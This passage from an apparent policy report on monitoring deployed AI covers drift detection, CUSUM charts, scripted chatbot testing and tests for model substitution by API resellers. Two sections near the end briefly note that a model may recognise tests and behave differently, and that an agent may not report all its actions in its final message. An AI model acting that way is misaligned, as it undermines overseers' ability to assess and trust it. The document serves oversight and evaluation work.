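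They then altered the classifier's internal numbers directly, in ways that mathematically could not affect any of its 18 outputs. The internal detector raised an alarm all six times, and the output detector never did. These changes could not harm patients through the classifier's answers, so the internal alarms were correct about the change but useless as a warning of harm. Both classifiers had scored below the minimum accuracy the team set in advance, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to commercial products, but two better classifiers showed the same pattern.

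A real event can also change a system's inputs without changing its accuracy figures. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital group in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The classifier looked for 14 conditions, which did not include COVID-19, and its average AUC for those conditions stayed about the same through the first wave. A detector that combined compressed versions of the images with the classifier's outputs picked up both the start and the end of the wave, though with a delay.

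Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially. The combined detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30%, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Sample size also affected detection. The detector never detected an increase in male patients with 500 images, and even with 4,000 the increase had to reach 40%. A hospital with 718 scans a month would take over five months to collect 4,000.

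Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. A vendor may have raised the alarm threshold, or radiologists may have begun to report tiny bleeds they used to ignore. But a monitor that tracks only errors cannot distinguish a changed system from a harder mix of cases. *What Changed?* (2026) tested several error-tracking detectors on artificial data in which the inputs shifted but the rule for the correct answer did not. Even the detectors tuned to give no false alarms on stable data raised a false alarm when the inputs shifted, and retraining the model, the usual response, would have been a mistake.

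Comparing all three measurements narrows down the cause:

| Inputs | Outputs | Accuracy | Possible explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Steady | Steady | The system ignores the change, or too few cases show its effect | Accuracy in the group that grew |
| Changed | Changed | Steady | The condition has become more common | Share flagged against share confirmed |
| Steady | Changed | Steady or lower | An update or a new threshold | The version history |
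| Steady | Steady | Lower | Doctors now define or report the condition differently | The source of the ground truth |
| Changed | Changed | Lower | Harder cases, a faulty scanner or an update | The current and old versions on stored scans |

### When the right answer comes late

A model's accuracy can't be calculated until someone knows the correct answers. For an emergency scan, a radiologist's report provides the answer quickly. A model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days can't be fully scored for at least 30 days, and in breast screening, a cancer that the software missed may not be found for years.

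Early results can also make the system look more accurate than it is. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious may have a biopsy within weeks, while a cancer that everyone missed is found only when the patient develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. For the first few months, nearly all known cancers will therefore be ones detected at screening. To avoid this bias, an authority can compare January's patients with July's after each group has had a year of follow-up, and leave the most recent months out of the trend.

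Hospitals often have to measure a tool's accuracy against a substitute for the true diagnosis. The radiology societies' statement proposes the radiologist's final report, where one is available. This works well if the radiologist has not seen the software's result, as in Geneva. It works less well if the software has influenced the report, because a radiologist who trusts the software may miss the same cases, and each shared miss raises the software's apparent sensitivity. If a tool catches 84 of 100 bleeds and radiologists find the other 16 themselves, the records show a sensitivity of 84%. If the radiologists overlook four of those 16, the records contain only 96 bleeds, and sensitivity appears to be 84/96, or 87.5%.

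Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, looked for signs of such growing trust at two NHS trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the findings of commercial X-ray software in ten sessions of 18 cases. At one trust, where experienced radiographers had time set aside for the task, agreement with the software did not rise. At the other, trainee radiologists fitted the sessions around their clinical work, and their estimated agreement rose from about 70% to 83%. No individual reader's change was large enough to confirm. The study did not have the correct answers for the cases, so it cannot show whether these readers had become careless or had rightly learned to trust the software.

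Programs that extract diagnoses from written reports can also drift. Kore and colleagues cite evidence that doctors write more negatively about obese patients, so a rise in obesity could make the extracted labels less accurate even if the AI system under test had not changed. Having radiologists re-read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's output avoids both problems, but it takes up their time.

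### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Many systems attach a probability to each answer. If those probabilities are reliable, a monitor can use them to estimate how many bleeds the software has caught and missed:

estimated sensitivity = total probability of the flagged scans / total probability of all scans

Suppose the software flags 10 scans with an average probability of a bleed of 80% and passes 90 with an average of 2%. The flagged scans should contain 8 bleeds and the others 1.8, so estimated sensitivity is 8/9.8, or 82%. But drift can make the probabilities unreliable. If a new scanner makes the software overconfident, the estimate may rise while true sensitivity falls.

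Badea and colleagues tested whether monitors could predict how much previously unseen kinds of image change would harm a classifier's accuracy. They mainly measured harm by the increase in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the condition was present and 0 if not). The shift in the classifier's average probability predicted this increase with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average harm seen before. When they measured harm by AUC instead, the same signal did 63% worse than the simple guess. A separate model trained to predict the classifier's errors explained only 6–8% of the variation in them.

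So these estimates are best for deciding which scans to check first. Kore and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use drift alarms to decide when to pay for expert labels. That saves money, but an alarm that monitors only the inputs would miss a change in how doctors define a bleed, so the hospital should still label a small random sample every month.

### When the system's advice changes the outcome

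A model that predicts septic shock may prompt a doctor to prevent it, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a "victim of its own success". A bleed detector does not have this problem, because it does not affect whether the patient already has a bleed.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would go into shock without treatment, and misses another 20 who would. Its sensitivity is 60/80, or 75%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 60 cases. The records now show 30 cases of shock among flagged patients and 20 among the rest, so measured sensitivity is 30/50, or 60%, and the measured share of correct alarms has dropped from 60% to 30%. The model has not changed, and its alarms have helped prevent 30 cases of shock. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision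 Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as a model becomes more successful. A regulator that looked only at measured accuracy could withdraw the most useful products.

Overseers who look only for a drop in accuracy can miss a model that harms patients, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. If a model predicts that a patient will do badly regardless of treatment, doctors may hold back treatment, and the patient then does badly, so the prediction appears correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after release while its use harms patients. It also shows that a decline in a model's ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients can be a sign that using the model has helped.

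One solution is to withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. This gives an unbiased estimate, but *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* objects on ethical grounds that once doctors rely on a model, patients without its output may be at risk or get less than their share of attention. Outages offer a limited substitute because nobody sees the output while the system is down, but they may not happen at random.

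*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that the monitoring target has to be causal when people act on a model's predictions. In its example, a model predicts unplanned readmissions and hospitals respond with follow-up care. An authority would have to decide whether to measure how many patients return or how many would have returned if nobody had acted on the prediction. It can count the patients who return from ordinary records. To estimate how many would have returned, it needs an experiment or strong assumptions about which patients got follow-up care and why. At a minimum, the records must show whether a doctor saw the prediction and what treatment followed.

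### Pooling hospitals

Even with perfect ground truth, a single hospital may have too few cases to detect drift. Suppose a tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, which doubles the number of bleeds it misses. A hospital with ten bleeds a month would expect one miss a month at 90% sensitivity. An exact one-sided 5% test would set the alarm at four misses, because three or more would occur 7% of the time even if sensitivity had not changed.

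| | Bleeds in the month | Misses needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 90% sensitivity | Chance of an alarm at 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 12% |
| Ten hospitals pooled | 100 | 16 | 4.0% | 87% |

The single hospital could also collect 100 bleeds, but this would take ten months, during which the tool would keep missing twice as many bleeds as before. This is a strong practical reason for someone above the hospital level to collect the data.

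Pooling works because the fault in this example affects every hospital. Suppose instead that nine hospitals stay at 90% and the tenth, which has installed a new scanner, drops to 50%. Pooled sensitivity falls only to 86%, or 14 expected misses, and the pooled test has a 31% chance of raising an alarm. The tenth hospital's own test has an 83% chance of raising one, because the system is now expected to miss five of that hospital's ten cases.

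The overall detection rate can hide a failure in one group of patients in the same way. Suppose that subdural bleeds make up 20 of every 100 bleeds, and that the tool catches 70% of them and 95% of the others, or 90% overall. If it starts catching only 50% of subdural bleeds, the overall rate again falls only to 86%. If subdural bleeds also drop to 10 of every 100 bleeds that month, the overall rate rises to 90.5%, and the tool appears to have improved.

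Averages over different diseases can also hide changes in performance. When Kore and colleagues changed the share of patients from particular hospital sites, the classifier's average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for some individual diseases changed more.

An authority therefore needs a pooled test for faults that every hospital shares, and separate tests for each hospital and for the patient groups most at risk. More tests bring more false alarms. If ten hospitals each have a 1.3% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one that month is 12%. The authority should also choose the patient groups beforehand, since anyone who searches through enough of them afterwards will find one that looks bad.

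### Adding up small changes over time

A monthly test ignores the months before it, so a small but lasting decline can go unnoticed for a long time. Repeating the test also adds to the false alarms. The pooled test's 4% risk each month becomes a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, deals with both problems by keeping a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

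Here x(t) is the number of misses above the baseline in month t, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. Because the total cannot go below zero, a run of good months cannot offset later misses and hide a failure.

A study led by FDA scientists, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), gives the common settings as k = σ/2 and h = 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation when performance is normal. With 100 bleeds a month and 90% sensitivity, the baseline is 10 misses a month and σ is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 3, so k is 1.5 and h is 12. If sensitivity drops to 80%, misses rise to about 20 a month, and the total grows by 8.5 a month and passes 12 in the second month. If sensitivity drops only to 87%, the total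 grows by 1.5 a month and takes about eight months to reach 12.

The usual rule sets k at half the smallest shift worth catching. A larger k makes the chart slower to notice small shifts but steadier in normal times. The threshold h then fixes the balance between false alarms and delay. SAS, which makes statistical software, describes a way of choosing k and h by the average run length, meaning the average number of samples before an alarm. For normally distributed data with k = σ/2:

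| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to catch a shift of one σ |
|---|---|---|
| 4σ | About 340 samples | About 8 samples |
| 5σ | About 940 samples | About 10 samples |

Collecting 340 samples takes 28 years at one a month but less than a year at one a day, and an authority that watches many products will reach that total sooner. Counts of rare misses do not follow a normal distribution closely, so a monitor should check these figures by simulation before relying on them.

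Zamzmi and colleagues tested their charts on 60 simulated days of 100 images each. From day 31, they raised the share of CT images taken in the wrong plane from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change. A simpler chart, which reacts only when a day's average is more than 3σ from normal, did not raise an alarm until day 34 and mostly stayed within its limits after that. When the researchers mixed children's X-rays into a stream of adult ones, the CUSUM chart reacted within a day, but it had also raised false alarms before the change. They did not test whether any diagnostic software had become less accurate, and their method does not identify the cause of a shift.

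*KAISEN* (2026) applied CUSUM charts to models that predict patients' risks. With a threshold of 6σ, the charts detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after an average of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. Missed shifts and false alarms almost never occurred on the same chart, so a single threshold for every hospital would be too strict for some and too lax for others. In a smaller test on diabetes and sepsis, a threshold of 8σ removed all the false alarms, but the average delay, during which a faulty model would have kept scoring patients, was about four times as long as at the lowest threshold.

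Luis and colleagues ran a more refined version on 898 X-rays at one of their trusts. Their charts compared each of the software's answers with what the patient's age and sex would predict, so an older population alone should not cause an alarm. An alarm meant the odds of the software reporting a condition seemed to have doubled or halved. One product triggered alarms for three conditions and the other for one, although neither vendor had updated its software. The researchers ran two charts for every condition, each with about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and did not correct for the number of charts, so some of the four alarms may be due to chance.

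The X-rays never left the hospital, and only summary results went to a central dashboard. This design, called federated monitoring, would suit an authority that wants figures from many hospitals without collecting patient records. But the researchers could not run these checks at the other trust, because its raw monitoring data expired after 30 days, before they extracted it. The study team also included staff of Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform.

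### What the FDA asked

Regulators are still working out which of these methods to ask for. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance recommending that developers of AI-enabled devices have a plan for monitoring them once they are on the market, according to Healthcare Dive. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued that September, asked how such monitoring works in practice, but it was not guidance and proposed no new rules.

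The agency asked which measures people use, how they define them, where the data come from, and how to divide the work between human experts and automated tools. It also asked what should trigger a closer assessment, how to define a decline in performance, and how users' habits affect a device over time. It particularly wanted methods that clinics already use at scale and that real-world evidence supports. Most of the experiments described above would not qualify, because they used simulated shifts or ran on past data.

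The American Hospital Association recommended stricter monitoring for higher-risk devices and lighter requirements for the rest, according to the trade magazine 24x7. It also wanted the FDA to build on its existing framework instead of creating a new one. Tiering makes sense given how expensive expert labelling is, but low-risk devices still need some monitoring because changes in how hospitals use them can make them riskier.

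The FDA is also developing its own tools. Its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists projects on unfamiliar inputs, drift and federated evaluation across hospitals. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* announces joint research on drift, among other subjects, and notes that there are currently no standardised tools or datasets for monitoring AI systems after deployment. Without them, two vendors could both report "no drift" after applying quite different tests.

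### Systems with no single correct answer

An authority can also compare the inputs, outputs and quality of systems that generate text with a baseline, but it needs different measurements. Two good summaries of the same hospital stay may have hardly a sentence in common, so there is no single correct answer to check against, as there is when a system looks for a bleed on a scan. A chatbot's users also raise new subjects all the time.

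The authority can monitor inputs by sorting conversations by topic, with a tool such as Clio, and tracking each topic's share. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) notes that people's prompts and expectations keep changing as they gain experience with a model. An alarm triggered by changes in the mix of topics would therefore go off constantly. The mix is more useful for interpreting other figures. Suppose that a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 5% of questions about medication and 1% of other health questions. If medication questions rise from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall rate of unsafe answers rises from 1.4% to 2.2%, although the chatbot behaves as before. A rate calculated with the old mix stays at 1.4%. The authority needs this adjusted rate to tell whether the chatbot has changed, and the overall rate to know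 how often users get unsafe answers.

It takes little effort to track output measures such as the length of replies, the share of requests the chatbot refuses and how often it tells people to seek urgent care. A sudden jump in any of these suggests an unannounced update, though it does not show whether the replies got better or worse.

Quality is harder to measure. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Google, rate health answers separately for accuracy, safety and usefulness, since an answer can be accurate and still unsafe. They combine fixed-answer questions with automated graders and expert reviewers. They also consider first what the user is trying to do. For someone checking symptoms, the main danger is that the reply doesn't mention a warning sign that needs urgent care. A reviewer can mark whether this happened, yes or no, and an authority can plot the failures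 on a CUSUM chart, as with missed bleeds.

They want developers and clinicians to set pass marks for each product according to its risks, instead of using the same ones for every product. This works for a company deciding whether to release a product, but not for a regulator comparing two symptom checkers.

An automated grader can also drift. The sycophancy grader in the earlier example flagged 6.7% of replies when 2% were truly sycophantic. If an update to the grader raised its false alarms from 5% to 7%, it would flag about 8.7%, and the chatbot would appear nearly a third more sycophantic. When the monitor has to replace the grader, it can score a stored set of old replies with both versions to see how much of any change comes from the grader. Experts also need to mark a fresh random sample regularly, because even a grader that has not changed can make more errors on new kinds of conversation.

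Users ask different questions from month to month, so live conversations can't show how a system's performance on the same question changes over time, however well they are graded. An authority that wants to measure this has to ask the question itself in scripted tests.

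## Testing a live system's behaviour from outside

In a scripted test, the tester asks a product prepared questions at regular intervals and compares the replies. Anyone with an account can do this, so an authority does not need the provider's logs or cooperation. Researchers began running such tests soon after ChatGPT appeared. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 standard test collections, some monthly and some daily. The best-known early study found large changes in ChatGPT's behaviour, but its most famous result also showed that a badly chosen set of questions can easily mislead.

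### ChatGPT and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

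However, all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), reported a second test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". These results suggest that GPT-4 had not lost the ability to recognise primes, because it never had it, and that only its usual guess had changed.

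Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On this expanded set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what a model would score by answering "composite" every time. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The March score of 84% may reflect a shortcut rather than real skill. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30 to rule out such shortcuts. The matching scores could be a coincidence, since Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers closely and found the reasoning mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven.

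GPT-4's behaviour had certainly changed. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, even though the question told it to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They accept that knowing the capability is still there may not help users whose prompts stop working. An authority will usually care most about behaviour, but it should not report a change in behaviour as a loss of capability.

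### Designing a monthly test

To measure how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to health questions, an authority can use a fixed set of questions and a secret set that it replaces every month. The fixed set is better for detecting change, but its questions may end up in a model's training data. Narayanan and Kapoor list this problem, known as contamination, among the hard problems of testing language models. If the chatbot improves on the fixed questions but not on the secret ones, contamination is a likely explanation.

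To keep the secret sets equally hard on average, the authority can write a large bank of questions in advance and draw each month's set from it at random. Both sets should include harmless questions that a chatbot should answer plainly. Otherwise a chatbot that refuses to discuss health would get full marks, much as a model that always answered "prime" did on the first version of the prime-number test. The authority should also ask each question in several wordings, because a small change in wording can change the answer.

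Because a chatbot's replies vary, the tester has to ask each question more than once. If a question produces an unsafe reply 5% of the time, a tester who asks it once will probably see nothing wrong. Asking it 59 times gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply.

Repetition is more useful for the fixed set than for the secret one. Suppose that the authority asks 100 questions ten times each, and that unsafe replies rise from 5% in May to 8% in June. If the questions are the same in both months, the margin of error on the difference is at most

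1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points, so the three-point rise is probably real. If the questions are new each month, June's may simply be harder. In the extreme case, where each question always gets a safe reply or always an unsafe one, the ten repeats add no information. The authority then has only 100 useful results a month, and the margin grows to 6.8 points. It should therefore repeat a modest number of fixed questions many times, and ask a large number of secret questions once or twice each.

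Testers should use ordinary free and paid accounts in the app or on the website, because API results can be quite different, as Kirgis and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Each test should start in a new conversation, with memory and personal instructions switched off unless the test is about them.

For every reply, the testers save the full conversation, the date and time, the country, the type of account, the app version, the displayed model name and all visible settings. A consumer app may not show an exact model version, so the authority may know only that the replies changed between two dates. It can then ask what the provider updated in between.

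### Grading the replies

Graders should not know which month or version a reply comes from, because a grader who has heard about a bad update may look for faults. The authority can remove the dates, shuffle the replies and mix in some from earlier months.

If an automated grader marks the replies, people have to check its marks. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question for practitioners. When unsafe replies are rare, a simple random sample is inefficient because most of the replies in it will be harmless. It is better to sample separately from the replies the grader flagged and those it passed.

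Suppose the grader flags 70 of 1,000 replies. Experts read all 70 and agree that 45 are unsafe. They also read one in five of the 930 replies it passed, or 186, and find two more unsafe ones, which suggests about ten among all 930. The best estimate is 55 unsafe replies, or 5.5%, of which the grader missed about 18%. The estimate of ten is rough because it rests on only two replies, but if the experts had checked only the flagged replies, they would have found none of the unsafe ones the grader passed.

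The FDA is paying for a much larger trial of automated grading. It awarded Cognita Imaging a $1.29 million research contract to develop and validate a panel of language models that grades radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The 18-month contract took effect on 22 June 2026.

The panel will grade reports by both doctors and AI systems, using about one million patient exams. Studies with human readers typically cover only a few hundred cases, which is too few to draw many conclusions about rare diseases or particular makes of scanner. Using several models should reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. Radiologists will review the significant disagreements and decide whether each one came from an error by the AI that wrote the report, an error by the panel or an ambiguous case.

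The graders may all make the same mistake. Suppose that 20,000 of the million reports contain a serious error and that each of three graders misses 10% of the errors. If they err independently, all three will miss only about 20. If they tend to miss the same errors, all three could miss as many as 2,000, and no disagreement would alert a radiologist. Radiologists should therefore also read a random sample of the reports on which the graders agree. If they read 300 that all three graders passed and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such reports contain one.

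Cognita is a subsidiary of Mosaic Clinical Technologies and part of the Radiology Partners group, so the company validating the graders has commercial ties to radiology. Those ties do not make its results wrong, but the FDA would be wise to have someone else repeat part of the validation before relying on the panel to judge products.

### Checking whether it is still the same model

A full behavioural test every day would be expensive, so an authority can instead run a cheap daily test of whether the model has changed, and repeat the full test when it has. The same methods can reveal whether a company that sells access to another developer's model is supplying that model. This matters for any hospital or small firm that builds a product on such a service.

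The basic design comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the live service, then compares them position by position. The test counts how many tokens (words or pieces of words) two replies have in common at the same positions, and calculates

distance = average match within the trusted replies + average match within the live replies − 2 × average match between the two groups

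If two trusted replies match at 20 positions on average, two live replies at 24, and a trusted and a live reply at 18, the distance is 20 + 24 − 2 × 18 = 8. To see whether chance could explain this distance, the tester shuffles all the replies into two random groups and recalculates it, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

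Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model to save money or added a hidden watermark to its output, using 25 prompts and ten replies to each. They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1.

Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this and states that nobody shared the results with any of the companies before publication. The researchers also released their code and data, so others can check the result.

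#### Honest differences between services

A service can differ from the trusted copy even when the company running it isn't cheating. For example, companies choose different standing instructions and temperatures (a setting that controls how random the replies are). In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried several tests on genuine models with varied instructions and settings. The test by Gao and colleagues raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials.

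Loosening the threshold prevents these false alarms but can also stop the test from detecting real substitutions. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted the test by Gao and colleagues to look for services that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. When they set the threshold high enough to allow for honest variation, the test, using 200 requests, never detected a service that had replaced 10% of its replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) also found that tests based only on text are poor at detecting small changes and partial substitution.

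Mei and colleagues' own method uses the fact that an honest setting tends to shift all the replies together, while a substitute model adds individual replies that look odd. The tester runs the claimed model on a separate computer and works out how surprising it would find each reply:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of a reply is the sum of −log(p) over its tokens, where p is the probability the claimed model gives to each token. The method first adjusts the temperature so that the z-scores of the whole batch centre on zero, then counts the replies with a z-score above 3. A few replies score this high even when the settings are as claimed, so the method raises an alarm only when more than about five to eight in 200 do, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

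The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest services. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. The method had a 33% chance of detecting one supplier's copy of that release in short replies and a 69% chance in long ones, but it almost never detected another supplier's copy in long replies.

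An alarm does not prove fraud. The method flagged one service in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% of tests with long ones, although that company openly says it adds its own instructions. The method also requires the model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

Fang and colleagues designed a test for closed models that uses the official service as the trusted copy. The test consists of questions about obscure facts at the limit of the model's knowledge. A model often gives the same wrong answer to such a question repeatedly, while other models give different ones. The researchers keep the questions that the official model answers consistently, measure how often its answers still vary, and test whether the suspect service's answers differ from the official ones significantly more often than that.

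Across 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense, with no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine models. It also detected all 60 substitutions in the trials with varied instructions and settings, again without a false alarm. Partial substitution was harder to detect. With two rounds of questions, the test reached a 95% detection rate only when 15–34% of requests went to a much cheaper model, or 22–55% to one of similar quality.

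Fang and colleagues then tested 28 services on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, two of which were close to the threshold. Six of the flagged services claimed to offer Anthropic's Claude models. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the test flagged the cheaper service on five platforms and the more expensive service on one.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined model substitution by unofficial resellers, which give people access to models in countries where the developer does not offer them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 services tested, 11 failed an identity test. All 24 came from three popular resellers out of the 17 that the researchers had found, so the results are weak evidence about the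 other 14 and no evidence about official providers.

#### Watching for changes over time

An authority that has already assessed a model mainly needs to know whether the provider has changed it since. It can check this by comparing the model's current replies with its earlier ones, without needing the weights.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour and asked for one token in return, along with log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of several possible tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly between requests, but a change to the model shifts their averages. Over more than four months, the team found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights.

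It is unclear how many of these suspected changes were real. The researchers set a strict threshold because they could not check the answers. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. An authority with the legal power to demand information could have settled the matter by writing to the companies.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. The team developed it because only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities. They set the temperature to zero, at which a model should nearly always give the same first word in reply to a given prompt, and searched for prompts where two words are tied as the most likely. A tiny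 change to the model breaks the tie, so one of the words should then appear nearly every time. With five such prompts and three replies to each, an unchanged model would rarely give three identical replies to every prompt. If each tie is exactly even, the chance is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

One team monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A company's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of one Mistral model by an entirely different one. The method needs suitable prompts, which the team found for only 78% of the 131 services it searched.

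| Test | What the tester needs | Size of one test | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A trusted copy or earlier replies | 250 replies | Median 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models | Under $1 per test |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights | 200 replies | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of replies replaced | Under $0.16 per test, plus a few minutes of computing |
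| Fang and colleagues | The official service | 105–681 questions | 155 of 155 full substitutions | Up to $0.67 per test, plus set-up |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Log probabilities | Ten one-token replies from each period | AUC 0.92 for small changes | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | Text only | 15 one-word replies | AUC 0.90 for small changes | $2.20 a year, hourly |

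The AUC here measures how well a test distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones. The detection figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested for different kinds of change.

All of these tests are affordable, but false alarms could be a problem. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year for each product, so the authority should repeat a positive test before acting on it. It should also continue its monthly behavioural tests even when the identity tests detect no change, because most identity tests use the API, and a provider can change its consumer app without changing the API version. Identity tests also don't show whether a change made the product better or worse.

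### What outsiders miss

A provider may treat known testers differently from other customers. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit because contact could have changed the services. They also caution that passing once does not prove a service will stay the same. An authority can run the same test from ordinary accounts and from an account it has declared to the provider, then investigate any difference. The law could also forbid providers from giving an authority's testers special treatment.

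A model may also recognise a test even if the provider does nothing to help it. Questions from real use are less likely to look artificial than questions written for a test. Mei and colleagues took some of their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An authority could use donated conversations, with personal details removed, and replace them regularly. It still could not rule out that the model behaves differently in tests, so it should compare its results with evidence from actual users.

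New test accounts have no history, whereas a chatbot may retain a regular user's worries, opinions and earlier conversations, so some failures may appear only after weeks of use. The authority can maintain a few accounts with invented life stories for months, but this is slow and will never cover the variety of real users. Using donated histories or having the provider run the authority's test on real long conversations can partly address this, though relying on the provider makes the testing less independent.

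AI agents are even harder to test from outside because they do much of their work inside private email accounts, company databases and payment systems. Their performance can also depend heavily on the people around them. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An authority could ask deployers to run an agent in a copy of their real systems, with invented customers and no real money, and let outsiders try to mislead it. The deployer would have to supply the logs, since the agent may not report everything it did in its final message.

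Terms of service may forbid automated questions, multiple accounts or accounts under false names. A company could then close a tester's account or threaten to sue. The AI Office's power to appoint evaluators probably would not protect a university team that tests a product on its own initiative.

The law could protect anyone who registers a test plan with the authority, sends too few requests to disrupt the service, and uses no real person's data without consent. The company would not learn of the plan until the test was over, when it would receive the conversations and have a chance to reply before publication. It could not close the testers' accounts or sue them over the test itself.

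## Finding harm through incident reports and active surveillance

Scripted tests show how a product treats invented users, so an authority needs other evidence to learn whether it has hurt real people. Passive reporting means waiting for someone to notice an incident and report it. Active surveillance means collecting data on a defined set of users or sites whether or not anyone has complained. Passive reporting is cheaper, and most of the law on AI incidents relies on it.

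### Who must report, and by when

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can file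 an incomplete report first. It must also investigate the incident, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

Article 73 will not apply in practice until the other high-risk duties start, in December 2027 or August 2028. Even then, makers of medical AI will use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights, because EU medical device law already has its own rules for reporting deaths and injuries.

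Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports similar to those in Article 73 and explicitly includes serious harm to mental health.

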